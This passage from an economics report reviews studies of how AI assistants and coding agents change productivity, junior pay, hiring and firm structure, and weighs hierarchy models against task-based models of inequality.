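In most experiments with AI assistants, the weakest performers gained the most, which is a large part of the case that AI will narrow pay gaps. The hierarchy model predicts that the gains will shift to the best performers once AI can complete work on its own. Software is the best place to test this because, within a few years, developers went from tools that suggest the next line of code to agents that take an assignment and return a finished change.

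### Assistants

In one of the most cited studies, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed the introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 customer support workers, who resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average with it. Novices and less skilled workers resolved 30 to 34 percent more, while the rate hardly changed for the most experienced, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). Guy Lichtinger notes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the quality of the most experienced workers' answers fell slightly.

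Cruces and colleagues also review two experiments on office work. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals, some of whom could use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users finished faster and their texts were 0.45 standard deviations better, with larger gains for those who initially wrote worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants in the lower half of initial performance improved the quality of their work by 43 percent and those in the upper half by 17 percent. These gains cut the ratio of the upper half's quality to the lower half's by 18 percent, since 1.17/1.43 is 0.82.

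Cui, Demirer and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyzed trials of GitHub Copilot with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. At the time, Copilot suggested code as the developer typed. Microsoft and Accenture chose at random who got the tool first, and the manufacturer gave it to some teams up to six weeks before others. Developers with access completed 26 percent more tasks. The increase was 27 to 39 percent for recent hires and juniors and 8 to 13 percent for seniors, according to Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*. The difference between juniors and seniors arose partly because juniors used Copilot more, so the effect per user probably differed less. The researchers couldn't see the code, so they couldn't tell whether the extra work was as good.

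Firms tend to hire similar people, so trials inside firms can't show much about people with very different schooling. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 Argentine adults from outside any firm. In late 2025, participants answered an email from a fictional boss, using several documents to work out what had gone wrong in the business. Some had a GPT-4.1 assistant. Without it, participants who had finished more than half of a post-school degree outperformed the rest by 0.548 standard deviations. With it, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large.

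All participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, so they kept a little of their gain, but they were still 0.200 behind the more educated participants who had used it. Participants who relied heavily on the AI did well on the main task even with little effort, but they did much better than others on the follow-up only if they had also put effort into the main task. The gap between the education groups closed mostly because the AI was available, as it does with assistant-only AI in the hierarchy model.

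### Where the stronger gained

Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten studies that report effects by skill. The gap between more and less skilled workers narrowed in seven, including one on legal work, and widened in three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and competitive debating. The entrepreneurs were business owners in Kenya who got advice from AI. The advice had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. A bad suggestion affects only one of a support worker's conversations, whereas an owner who follows one may lose money for months, so the ability to tell good advice from bad probably mattered more for the owners.

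The ability to use AI well may not go with the usual signs of skill. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a trial in which people comparable to early-career professionals taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Their skill at drawing out, filtering and checking the AI's answers predicted who gained, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were bad at this gained little or did worse. In this case, a forecaster who ranked juniors by current pay would misidentify who gains.

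The finding in *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest to reconcile with the Copilot trials. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits (saved sets of code changes) by 160,097 developers, and compared the output of the same American developers as their AI use changed. Developers who went from no AI to the average American rate at the end of 2024, 29 percent of functions, made 3.6 percent more commits. Senior developers made 6.2 percent more. The effect on early-career developers was not significant, though newcomers used AI for 37 percent of their code and the most experienced developers for 27 percent.

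With much the same generation of tools, juniors gained most inside three companies and nothing measurable in open-source projects. The setting might explain the difference. A junior at Microsoft gets a defined task and has colleagues to review the result, while a newcomer to an open-source project often has to decide what needs doing. The company study also counts completed tasks, while the open-source study counts commits. The tools' autonomy can't explain the difference, because coding agents only spread in 2025. Daniotti and colleagues suspect that classification errors pull their estimates down, but such errors would have to be much worse for juniors to produce this pattern.

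### Coding agents

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the well-known trials all tested first-generation tools, which complete text or hold a conversation. Agentic tools made experienced developers 19 percent less productive in an early trial, run in 2025 by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The trial had only 16 developers, who had expected AI to speed them up, according to Fortune. Repeating the trial has been difficult. METR (2026) attributed selection problems in its newer data partly to developers not following the study design, and proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay.

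The largest study of successive AI coding tools, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), is observational. It combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts most open-source code, with Microsoft's data on who used which tool. The study distinguishes autocomplete, interactive agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that work on a task independently and propose a change for review. It matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active one year earlier, and compared the two for 30 weeks.

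The table shows the rise in weekly commits 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, grouped by how active developers were before adoption. The last column counts only commits that autonomous agents wrote, as a percentage of the developer's earlier total. These commits are in addition to the interactive effect.

| Activity before adoption (average weekly commits) | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
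|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter (0.3 to 0.9) | +85% | +217% | +105% |
| Second quarter (1.4 to 3.3) | +26% | +113% | +35% |
| Third quarter (4.0 to 7.8) | +21% | +79% | +17% |
| Most active quarter (20 to 24) | +21% | +62% | +7% |

By this measure, greater autonomy hasn't shifted the gains towards the most active workers. The least active gain the most proportionally in every column, and the ratio between the most and least active quarters falls by about a third with autocomplete and by about half with interactive agents. In absolute terms, the most active gain more. With interactive agents, the most active quarter adds about 13 commits a week, while the least active quarter adds less than one.

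Activity is a poor measure of expertise, though. The data include only public commits, so a senior engineer who works on her employer's private code and occasionally fixes an open-source bug falls in the bottom quarter. Someone who made only four commits in eleven weeks can also triple that number with little help.

Developers may also adopt a tool when they have a lot to do, which would inflate all of these figures. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub plan had no lasting effect, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with 23 percent more commits. Even if that 23 percent were entirely spurious, most of the 109 percent average for interactive agents would remain.

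Much less of the gain reaches users. With interactive agents, lines of code rose by 741 percent, commits by 109 percent, pull requests (proposals to merge changes) by 65 percent and published releases by 20 percent. Many more new apps appeared in Apple's store and among Chrome extensions, but their total use was no higher than that of earlier ones.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with human effort such as reviewing. From the autocomplete data, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage. If AI made the previous stage's output unlimited and human effort stayed the same, their formula multiplies the next stage's output by

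(1 − 0.75)^(0.25/(0.25 − 1)) = 1.59

An unlimited supply of code would therefore raise output at the next stage by at most 59 percent. Interactive agents have already exceeded that limit in the step from lines to files, where the gain was 187 percent, probably because they also do part of the later stages. The production function is very stylized, as its inventors say, so the 59 percent is an illustration. But if reviewing is mostly senior work, the bottleneck makes seniors' time scarcer, which would raise their pay in either family of model even if juniors' commits grew faster.

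Reviewing code may also be getting harder. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, followed 518 open-source projects that adopted coding agents. Commits rose by 36 percent in projects with no earlier sign of AI tools. In projects that had used AI assistants before, they rose by 3 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. The code became more complex in both groups, by 35 percent in the first and 43 percent in the second. Commit counts don't include the work of maintaining that code.

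### Do experts gain more from agents?

The best evidence that they do comes from Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, who studied users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Junior developers were more likely to accept its autocomplete suggestions, and senior developers were more likely to accept code that its agent had written. This is the reversal that the hierarchy model would lead one to expect. An extra 6.6 years of experience, one standard deviation, went with an acceptance rate about 6 percent higher, and the pattern held after controls for role, sector and seniority, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*

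But a developer can accept more of an agent's code without getting more done. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Oskar Schulz offers three explanations for why experienced developers accept more of it. They may give agents better instructions, they may be more confident in judging the result, or they may hand over better-defined tasks, which agents finish more easily. If the third explanation is right, the difference comes from the mix of tasks and has little to do with expertise in directing AI. Schulz is the president of Cursor, which has an interest in the answer. The study's main result, a 39 percent rise in merged pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default, comes from comparing 24 organizations with 8 others.

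Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures something closer to output. Anthropic's researchers used its AI model, Claude, to analyze about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, from novice to expert, and whether there was hard evidence that the session had succeeded, such as code that passed its tests. The comparisons hold constant the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month and whether the user worked in software, so differences in task mix shouldn't affect the results much.

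Novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at the intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent of the others. Experts also got more done per instruction, with each message leading to about 12 agent actions, compared with 5 for a novice.

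The flat success rate from intermediate to expert doesn't fit the hierarchy model well. In the model, better solvers earn more from directing AI because more of their projects succeed, so the success rate should keep rising with expertise. In these data, a working knowledge of the subject is enough to get most of the benefit. The tasks may have been too easy to separate experts from competent users, or experts may gain by running more sessions at once, which a success rate per session doesn't measure.

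Training in programming mattered less than one would expect. In sessions that produced code, users in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time and users in other jobs 29 percent. In a task-based model, this would count as simplification of coding, with the returns shifting to knowledge of the problem the code is meant to solve.

These ratings are somewhat circular. One signal of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and a session that is going badly tends to make its user look like a novice. The gap between 15 and 30 percent is therefore probably too wide.

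It's also doubtful that any of these tools were autonomous in the model's sense. Claude Code's users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 developers with at least three years' experience, found that developers planned the work, supervised it closely and kept agents away from complex tasks and core business logic. These tools were assistants that could carry out long instructions. The agents that can now finish two in five freelance projects are newer than any of the data here.

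There is little evidence so far that gains shift to experts as AI becomes more autonomous. People who know the subject do better with agents than novices do, but further expertise adds little, and differences in the mix of tasks could explain much of the remaining expert advantage in the Cursor data. A cleaner test would give developers of different experience the same assignments and randomly assign each to work with autocomplete or an agent. METR's trouble with compliance suggests that this would be expensive.

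### One improvement, two samples

The results of even a clean trial may not generalize to the next version of the AI or to another group of workers. Benzell and Myers show why with a model in which each person has a separate skill level for each task and hands a task to the AI only if the AI does it better. Whether an improvement in the AI narrows the gap between workers depends on whether people who are good at one task are also good at others.

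Suppose two law firms each employ a strong and a weak associate, and each associate's output is the geometric mean of a drafting score and a judgment score, as in the earlier two-lawyer example. In both firms, the drafting scores are 4 and 1 and the judgment scores are 9 and 1. One associate has both high scores in firm A, while in firm B each associate has one of them. Both firms then get the same AI for drafting.

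| AI's drafting score | Firm A: strong and weak associate | Ratio | Firm B: strong and weak associate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 and 1 | 6.0 | 3 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 2.25 | 6 and 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 and 2 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 and 2 | 3.0 | 6 and 2 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 9 and 3 | 3.0 | 9 and 3 | 3.0 |

At a drafting level of 2.25, the AI helps only the weak associate in firm A and only the strong associate in firm B, because it drafts better than they do. A trial would therefore show AI narrowing the output gap between associates in firm A and widening it in firm B. Once the AI drafts better than every associate, their output differs only because of their judgment, and the two firms look the same.

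Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the difference in output, and by that measure it can fall and then rise within a single firm. In firm A, the difference falls from 5 to 4.5 to 4, then rises to 6, so extending the trend from the first three rows would give the wrong prediction for the fourth.

Firms like B may be common, because an employer who hires people of similar overall ability ends up with staff who are each weak at something different, even if people in the whole population who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. A trial among one firm's consultants and a trial among the general public could then give different results and both be right. The model also assumes that people know when the AI is better than they are, which presumably wasn't true of the Kenyan entrepreneurs who lost money.

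### From output to pay

The experiment in Argentina shows that output and pay can be only loosely connected. Cruces and colleagues paid participants up to 25,000 pesos (about $18) in gift cards, based on how each person ranked against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI. Both education groups therefore earned the same on average, with or without the AI, whatever the gap in their scores. Employers don't pay this way, but they don't pay in proportion to test scores either. The value of a worker's extra output depends on its price, on who else can produce it and on whether the employer still needs her to produce it.

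Lichtinger raises the related objection that each of these trials gives every participant the same task. In a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner manages clients, so a trial in which both write the same memo compares them on work that only the associate normally does.

Suppose juniors write 10 memos a week and sell them for $200 each, earning $2,000. Seniors could write 15, but they spend their time advising clients and earn $6,000. In a trial where both write memos, AI raises juniors' output by 43 percent and seniors' by 17 percent, the same gains as for the consultants. The ratio of senior to junior output falls from 1.5 to 1.23. When the whole profession adopts the AI, juniors have 43 percent more memos to sell, and the price has to fall until clients buy them.

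| Rise in memos sold when the price falls by 1% | New price of a memo | Junior's weekly pay | Senior-to-junior pay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | $120 | $1,720 | 3.5 |
| 1% | $140 | $2,000 | 3.0 |
| 2% | $167 | $2,390 | 2.5 |

The trial result is the same in every row, but the pay gap, which was 3.0 before AI, widens, stays the same or narrows depending on the row. A forecaster who infers a narrower pay gap from the narrower output gap must assume that clients will buy enough extra memos to keep the price from falling by more than 30 percent. The table also holds seniors' pay fixed. If each memo needed a little of a senior's advice, seniors would earn more in every row.

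The trials also compare workers who have the AI with workers who don't, so they don't test what happens when an employer has the AI write the memo and does without the worker. Lichtinger argues that this may be the channel with the largest effect on inequality. In the earlier two-lawyer example, AI that made judgment easier narrowed the pay gap, and AI that took over drafting widened it. A trial of an AI assistant can inform a guess about the first effect but not the second.

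Help between colleagues can also distort a trial. If a novice asks the AI questions she used to ask a senior colleague, and that senior is in the comparison group, the senior's output rises too. The trial then understates the AI's benefit to the firm and misses the senior's gain. Giving the AI to whole teams and recording how seniors use the time they save would avoid this.

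## Evidence on pay, hiring and the structure of firms

In most trials of AI assistants, weaker performers gained the most. Since 2022, however, American firms have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and in knowledge-intensive industries they have probably also paid new juniors less. Both knowledge-hierarchy and task-based models can produce this result if AI does juniors' work instead of helping them with it.

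### Starting pay in knowledge-intensive industries

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, come closest to testing a pay forecast for expert work. They study US firms in information, finance, real estate, professional services, company management and administrative services. They examine whether pay fell more after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 in occupations with higher scores for exposure to language models.

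Most of the results use data from Revelio, a company that assembles career histories from online résumés, and compare occupations within the same firm and year. Suppose a bank hires both copywriters, who have a high exposure score, and building managers, who have a low one. If starting pay in the two jobs grew at the same rate until 2022 and copywriters' pay then fell 5 percent behind, the 5 percent gap counts as the effect of exposure. Pay in more and less exposed occupations did move together from 2018 to 2022.

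By the first half of 2026, each additional point of exposure to AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered the logarithm of junior starting pay by 0.181. An occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure scores about 0.43 higher than one at the 10th, so its junior starting pay fell by 1 − e^(−0.181 × 0.43), or 7.5 percent, relative to the less exposed occupation. The same comparison gives a fall of 3.2 percent for mid-level positions and 1.8 percent for senior positions. The senior estimate is not statistically significant, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 5 percent to a gain of about 1 percent.

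New senior positions in these data pay about 2.8 times as much as new junior ones. If pay fell by 7.5 percent for the junior positions and 1.8 percent for the senior ones, that ratio would rise to about 3.0.

The evidence fits poorly with forecasts in which AI simplifies tasks or can only advise, because juniors should then gain the most. The timing is also a problem for the hierarchy model. Junior pay was already falling in 2023, when AI could finish almost no projects alone and the model would have treated it only as an assistant. However, a partner who asks a chatbot for a first draft is arguably already using it as a worker. If so, forecasters have to find out how firms use an AI system, and can't infer this from tests of what it can do unsupervised. The task-based model has less trouble with the timing, since it only requires that firms need juniors for less of the drafting.

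Junior pay fell at every age, and the largest estimated fall is for juniors over 40. AI has probably made the work itself less valuable, because most juniors over 40 are not apprentices. If pay had fallen only for people in their twenties, it might have meant that firms were charging more for training through lower starting salaries.

### How solid the pay figures are

When Revelio doesn't have an actual salary for a job, it uses a statistical model to predict pay from the job title, employer, seniority, location, tenure and year. These predictions can't capture differences in pay between two new associates with the same title at the same firm. The study can therefore measure gaps between ranks, but it can't test a forecast of the 90-10 ratio within an occupation.

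Azar and colleagues checked the modeled figures against two other sources. Across all ranks, pay in job advertisements fell by 8.7 percent, compared with 10.8 percent for modeled starting pay. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational wage survey, the fall was 4.9 percent in 2025. A smaller fall is expected in the survey because it covers everyone in an occupation and existing salaries adjust slowly. But the survey result depends heavily on weights that make the more and less exposed occupations comparable. Without them, the average fall since 2022 shrinks from 4.6 percent to about 1.3 percent.

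The 10.8 percent figure is also odd because it exceeds the fall at each of the three ranks. Weighted by the usual mix of new positions, those falls average about 5 percent. The rest must come from a shift towards lower-paid ranks within the exposed occupations, or from differences in the samples and weights behind the separate estimates. Adding controls for education, experience and demographics changes the overall estimate little, but none of these holds rank constant. Forecasts of the gap between juniors and seniors should use the figures by rank, not the overall estimate.

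Interest rates started rising in March 2022, and remote work had spread through the same occupations that AI affects. Comparing jobs within one firm and year removes the effect of anything that hit the whole firm, such as more expensive borrowing. For remote work, the study controls for how often employers offered it in each occupation before ChatGPT. Dropping that control barely changes the estimate across all ranks, from −0.140 to −0.130. A stricter comparison, only among specialties within the same detailed occupation, gives a larger fall (−0.220). A shock unrelated to AI could still explain the result if it hit the exposed specialties hardest, but that is a much narrower possibility than a general slump in office work.

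### Two versions, two comparisons

The results in the first version of the study, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), looked much more like what the hierarchy model predicts.

| | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Firms with exposed staff against the least exposed fifth of firms | More against less exposed occupations within a firm |
| Junior starting pay | −6.3% | −7.5% |
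| Mid-level starting pay | −5.9% | −3.2% |
| Senior starting pay | Stable or rising | −1.8%, not significant |
| Mix of new positions | Fewer junior, more mid-level | No estimate |
| Hierarchy model | Offered as an explanation | Not cited |

In the December version, the junior share of new positions at exposed firms fell by about 4 percent in 2024, and the mid-level share rose by about as much. New mid-level staff also had less education than before. Azar and colleagues interpreted these changes as the effect that Ide and Talamàs's model predicts for basic autonomous AI.

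Growth in mid-level jobs at lower pay resembles the hierarchy example, where some of the best workers become solvers and earn less afterwards. Autor and Thompson's task-based model predicts the same pattern if AI takes over the hardest part of a mid-level job. The lower education of mid-level hires fits the task-based explanation at least as well as the hierarchy one. The two explanations differ on whether the new mid-level staff spend their time answering other people's questions, which résumés don't record.

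IESE's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025) is a summary from the business school where two of the three researchers work. It still connects the findings to Ide and Talamàs after an update in October 2026. In their model, only the most knowledgeable people always gain, and only from autonomous AI, but the summary states that senior employees always benefit.

The August version compares occupations within a firm. This measures the displacement effect in task-based models more cleanly than the December comparison between firms, but it leaves out part of what the hierarchy model describes. Suppose a firm's partners start supervising AI agents, and as a result its associates in every specialty get worse help. The August comparison would miss this loss because it affects more and less exposed associates alike. The December comparison would pick it up, but it would also pick up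 anything else that set apart firms with many exposed jobs, such as a slump in software.

### Employers' power to set pay

The basic versions of both models assume that employers compete for workers, an assumption that now looks weaker in occupations exposed to AI. Azar and colleagues found that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure lowered the share of people who leave their employer each year by 3.0 percentage points, almost a fifth of its earlier level. Nearly all of the drop was in moves to another job, while exits into lasting joblessness hardly changed.

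Workers with fewer offers elsewhere are less able to refuse low pay. The usual measure is the separation elasticity, the percentage by which departures fall when an employer pays 1 percent more. Employers may also raise pay because people are leaving, which would confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, the study uses only how well a firm pays in general, estimated from its pay in other occupations. In the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, the elasticity fell from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 2.9 afterwards.

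A standard formula converts the elasticity into a markdown, which is the gap between what a worker adds to the firm's revenue and what she earns, as a share of her pay:

markdown = 1 / (2 × separation elasticity)

For the most exposed fifth, the markdown rises from 9.7 to 17.0 percent. The table shows the markdowns as pay per $100 that a worker adds to revenue.

| Exposure of the job | Elasticity before | Elasticity after | Pay per $100 before | Pay per $100 after | Change in pay |
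|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.87 | 1.36 | $78.9 | $73.1 | −7% |
| Middle fifth | 2.29 | 1.44 | $82.1 | $74.2 | −10% |
| Highest fifth | 5.16 | 2.95 | $91.2 | $85.5 | −6% |

The markdown grew by 75 percent in the most exposed fifth and by 38 percent in the least exposed, but the most exposed workers started with a very small markdown. Taken at face value, the formula implies that the growing markdown reduced their pay slightly less than other people's. Employers' growing power could therefore have held down pay nearly everywhere, but it would not explain why pay fell further in exposed jobs.

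The study presents the formula only as an illustration, and weaker demand for exposed work could itself have reduced the number of offers. Both models include weaker demand, so this evidence doesn't favor either. It does weaken the forecast that assistant-only AI lifts juniors' pay to the level of the AI's knowledge, because that forecast depends on competition for workers.

### Fewer jobs for people in their early twenties

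The evidence on hiring is stronger than the evidence on pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. Since November 2022, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 10 percent in the rest. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

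Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent over the same period, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The gap among young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them, even though they left their jobs at a lower rate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost no matching difference in base pay, which conflicts with the fall in junior starting pay at the firms in Revelio's data. Their ADP data contain actual salaries, so they should be more accurate than Revelio's, but they leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of pay in the most exposed, high-income jobs.

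Average starting pay can also rise even when a firm cuts every offer. Suppose a firm used to hire ten analysts a year, five at $60,000 and five at $80,000, for an average of $70,000. If it cuts every offer by 5 percent and hires only two of the lower-paid analysts, the average rises to about $70,600. To guard against this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at new hires and at people who stayed with the same employer. Stayers' pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Young hires' starting pay had no clear link to exposure, and older hires' starting pay grew slightly faster in exposed jobs. Azar and colleagues found the opposite for older juniors, though the two groups aren't identical, since many older hires in the payroll data are senior.

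Danish evidence also suggests little or no effect on pay. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official earnings records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours through 2024. Their method compares people who took up chatbots with people who didn't, so it would miss a fall in the market wage that affected both groups.

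In the basic version of both models, wages adjust until everyone has work, so neither predicts fewer junior jobs at roughly unchanged pay. The closest match is the hiring freeze in Friebel and colleagues' model, which leaves the ratio of senior to junior pay unchanged. Salaries that are slow to adjust would produce a similar pattern for a few years. A forecaster who expects AI to widen pay gaps should therefore expect job openings to change first, and should not drop the forecast because salaries have barely moved.

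Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. In the payroll data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 points less in occupations one standard deviation higher in the first kind of use. This effect shrinks steadily with age. Working on tasks with the AI had no clear effect on employment growth for the young and went with about 2 points more growth for people in their forties.

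The task-based model suits this evidence because it separates automation from augmentation. The hierarchy model can explain the job losses associated with autonomous AI, but it has more trouble explaining the job gains. In that model, an AI that works alongside people should help the least knowledgeable most, but experienced workers are the ones gaining jobs. The comparison is imperfect because the hierarchy model predicts pay, not headcount.

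### Is AI the cause?

Frank and colleagues argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) that exposed jobs were already losing ground before ChatGPT, and payroll data show the same earlier trend. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom by late 2022. The other 17 came afterwards and took exposed jobs well below their position in 2018 and 2019, so the fall was more than a return to normal.

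Iscenko and Curto Millet emphasize higher interest rates as the explanation for the gap between the most and least exposed jobs. But controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates only narrows the gap from 17.9 points to 17.8, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. The sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how rising rates affected software firms.

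Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, used online career profiles and job advertisements and found that the link weakens considerably once they account for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, and the link remained. The results may differ because of the data, or because one team identifies juniors by job title and the other by age.

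Controlling for education weakens the result most. Adding the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 to 9 points and leaves it only marginally significant. If the pandemic harmed recent graduates' skills, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces knowledge that people learn in college, the control removes part of that effect. AI's true effect could be anywhere between the two estimates.

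The payroll sample may also overstate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's data but only about 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it may have been zero. Most of the difference between the two sources is in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which are the relevant sectors for a forecast about consultants or lawyers, the gap was 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey.

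Two further comparisons suggest that AI is a cause. Young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen most in the states where people use Claude most, by about 19 percent for the most exposed fifth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) also shows that among home health aides, whose work AI can do little of, employment has grown fastest for people aged 22 to 25. Neither comparison proves causation, but an explanation based on a weak job market for all young people has to account for both.

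### Firms that adopted AI

Exposure scores describe what AI could do. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) complements them by studying firms that adopted it. The paper counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 US firms had done so, and they employed 16 percent of the people in the sample.

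Junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters of the start of 2023, while senior employment kept growing on its earlier trend. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm gives about the same figure, so a shock that affected the whole firm can't explain the decline. As in the payroll data, the firms mostly reduced junior employment by hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing more.

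The decline in junior hiring began within months of ChatGPT's release, which seems too early for firms to have reorganized their work around it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If so, the early figures partly reflect employers' forecasts, and junior hiring could recover if AI falls short of those forecasts.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also test the task-based model more directly, using a language model to match job advertisements to standard task descriptions and comparing how often each task appeared before and after ChatGPT. In junior advertisements at adopting firms, the frequency of the tasks most exposed to AI grew 15 to 17 percentage points less than that of the least exposed tasks, relative to other firms. Senior advertisements showed no such change. The estimate for juniors is only marginally significant, but the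 contrast with seniors is what we would expect if AI were displacing junior workers from these tasks.

They also looked for tasks that had moved from senior to junior advertisements, as should happen if AI lets juniors do harder work, and found none. This counts against simplification as the main effect so far, and so against forecasts that simplification will narrow pay gaps. However, job advertisements may lag behind what people do at work. The hierarchy model makes no prediction about which tasks appear in which advertisement, and it could account for the displacement result by treating AI as a new kind of worker.

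An earlier wave of AI had milder effects. Hampole and co-authors studied AI adoption between 2010 and 2023 and found that firms needed less labor for the exposed tasks, but also became more productive and hired for other work. Total employment hardly changed. The task-based model can explain this without a hierarchy, because its displacement and productivity effects nearly canceled out.

### Where experience pays

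AI exposure alone predicts very little about pay across occupations. *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis by Davis, compares 205 US occupations and finds no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since late 2022.

Davis finds that the link between AI exposure and wage growth depends on the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced people in an occupation earn more than beginners. In occupations with no premium, wage growth is 0.28 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure. At the median premium of 40 percent, the difference is −0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and in the tenth of occupations with the largest premiums it is about +0.2 points. If the relationship is linear, the difference becomes positive at a premium of about 50 percent.

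These effects are small. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure would lower pay over three years by perhaps 2 percent in an occupation with no premium and by less than half a percent in the median occupation. Both estimates are well below Azar and colleagues' 4.9 percent from the Bureau's survey, which covers a narrower set of industries. The two studies also use different exposure scores.

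Davis explains the pattern with Autor and Thompson's distinction between expert and inexpert tasks. Textbook knowledge is the expert part of a beginner's job but the routine part of an experienced worker's, so the same AI can replace beginners and help experienced workers. A hierarchy model with basic AI gives a similar result, and the evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also doesn't track beginners and experienced workers separately, so a rise in an occupation's average pay could also mean that firms stopped hiring beginners, whose low salaries had pulled the average down.

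### Layers, teams and who helps whom

Testing the hierarchy model's own predictions would require data on team sizes, promotions and who answers questions, and very little such data exists for the years since ChatGPT's release.

Among changes in firm structure, promotions are the best documented. In the December 2025 version of their study, Azar and colleagues found that exposed firms promoted somewhat more juniors to mid-level positions in 2023 and 2024, but the difference had disappeared by 2025. Promotions from mid-level to senior positions didn't change. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found a small rise in junior promotions at adopting firms. A rise is consistent with the hierarchy model's prediction for basic AI, but the change in the model's example was much larger, with the share of people who are solvers nearly doubling. A task-based model can also explain a small rise, since a firm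 that automates junior tasks has a reason to move its existing juniors to other work.

Juniors' share of staff has also declined slightly at exposed firms. In the December data, juniors made up 60 percent of the average firm's staff, or 1.5 juniors for every more senior person. If their share fell by one percentage point, the ratio would drop to 1.44. This ratio doesn't measure span of control, because it leaves out reporting lines and AI agents.

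Some of the fullest evidence on collaboration comes from a study of open-source software, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann and co-authors. Leading developers who received free access to GitHub Copilot spent more of their effort on code and less on managing projects, and did more of their work alone. The drop in collaboration fits the hierarchy model, in which an assistant that answers questions frees solvers from answering them. But a task-based model would also predict that people spend more time on a task when a tool makes them better at it. To tell the explanations apart, one would need to know whether other contributors asked these developers fewer questions or waited longer for answers.

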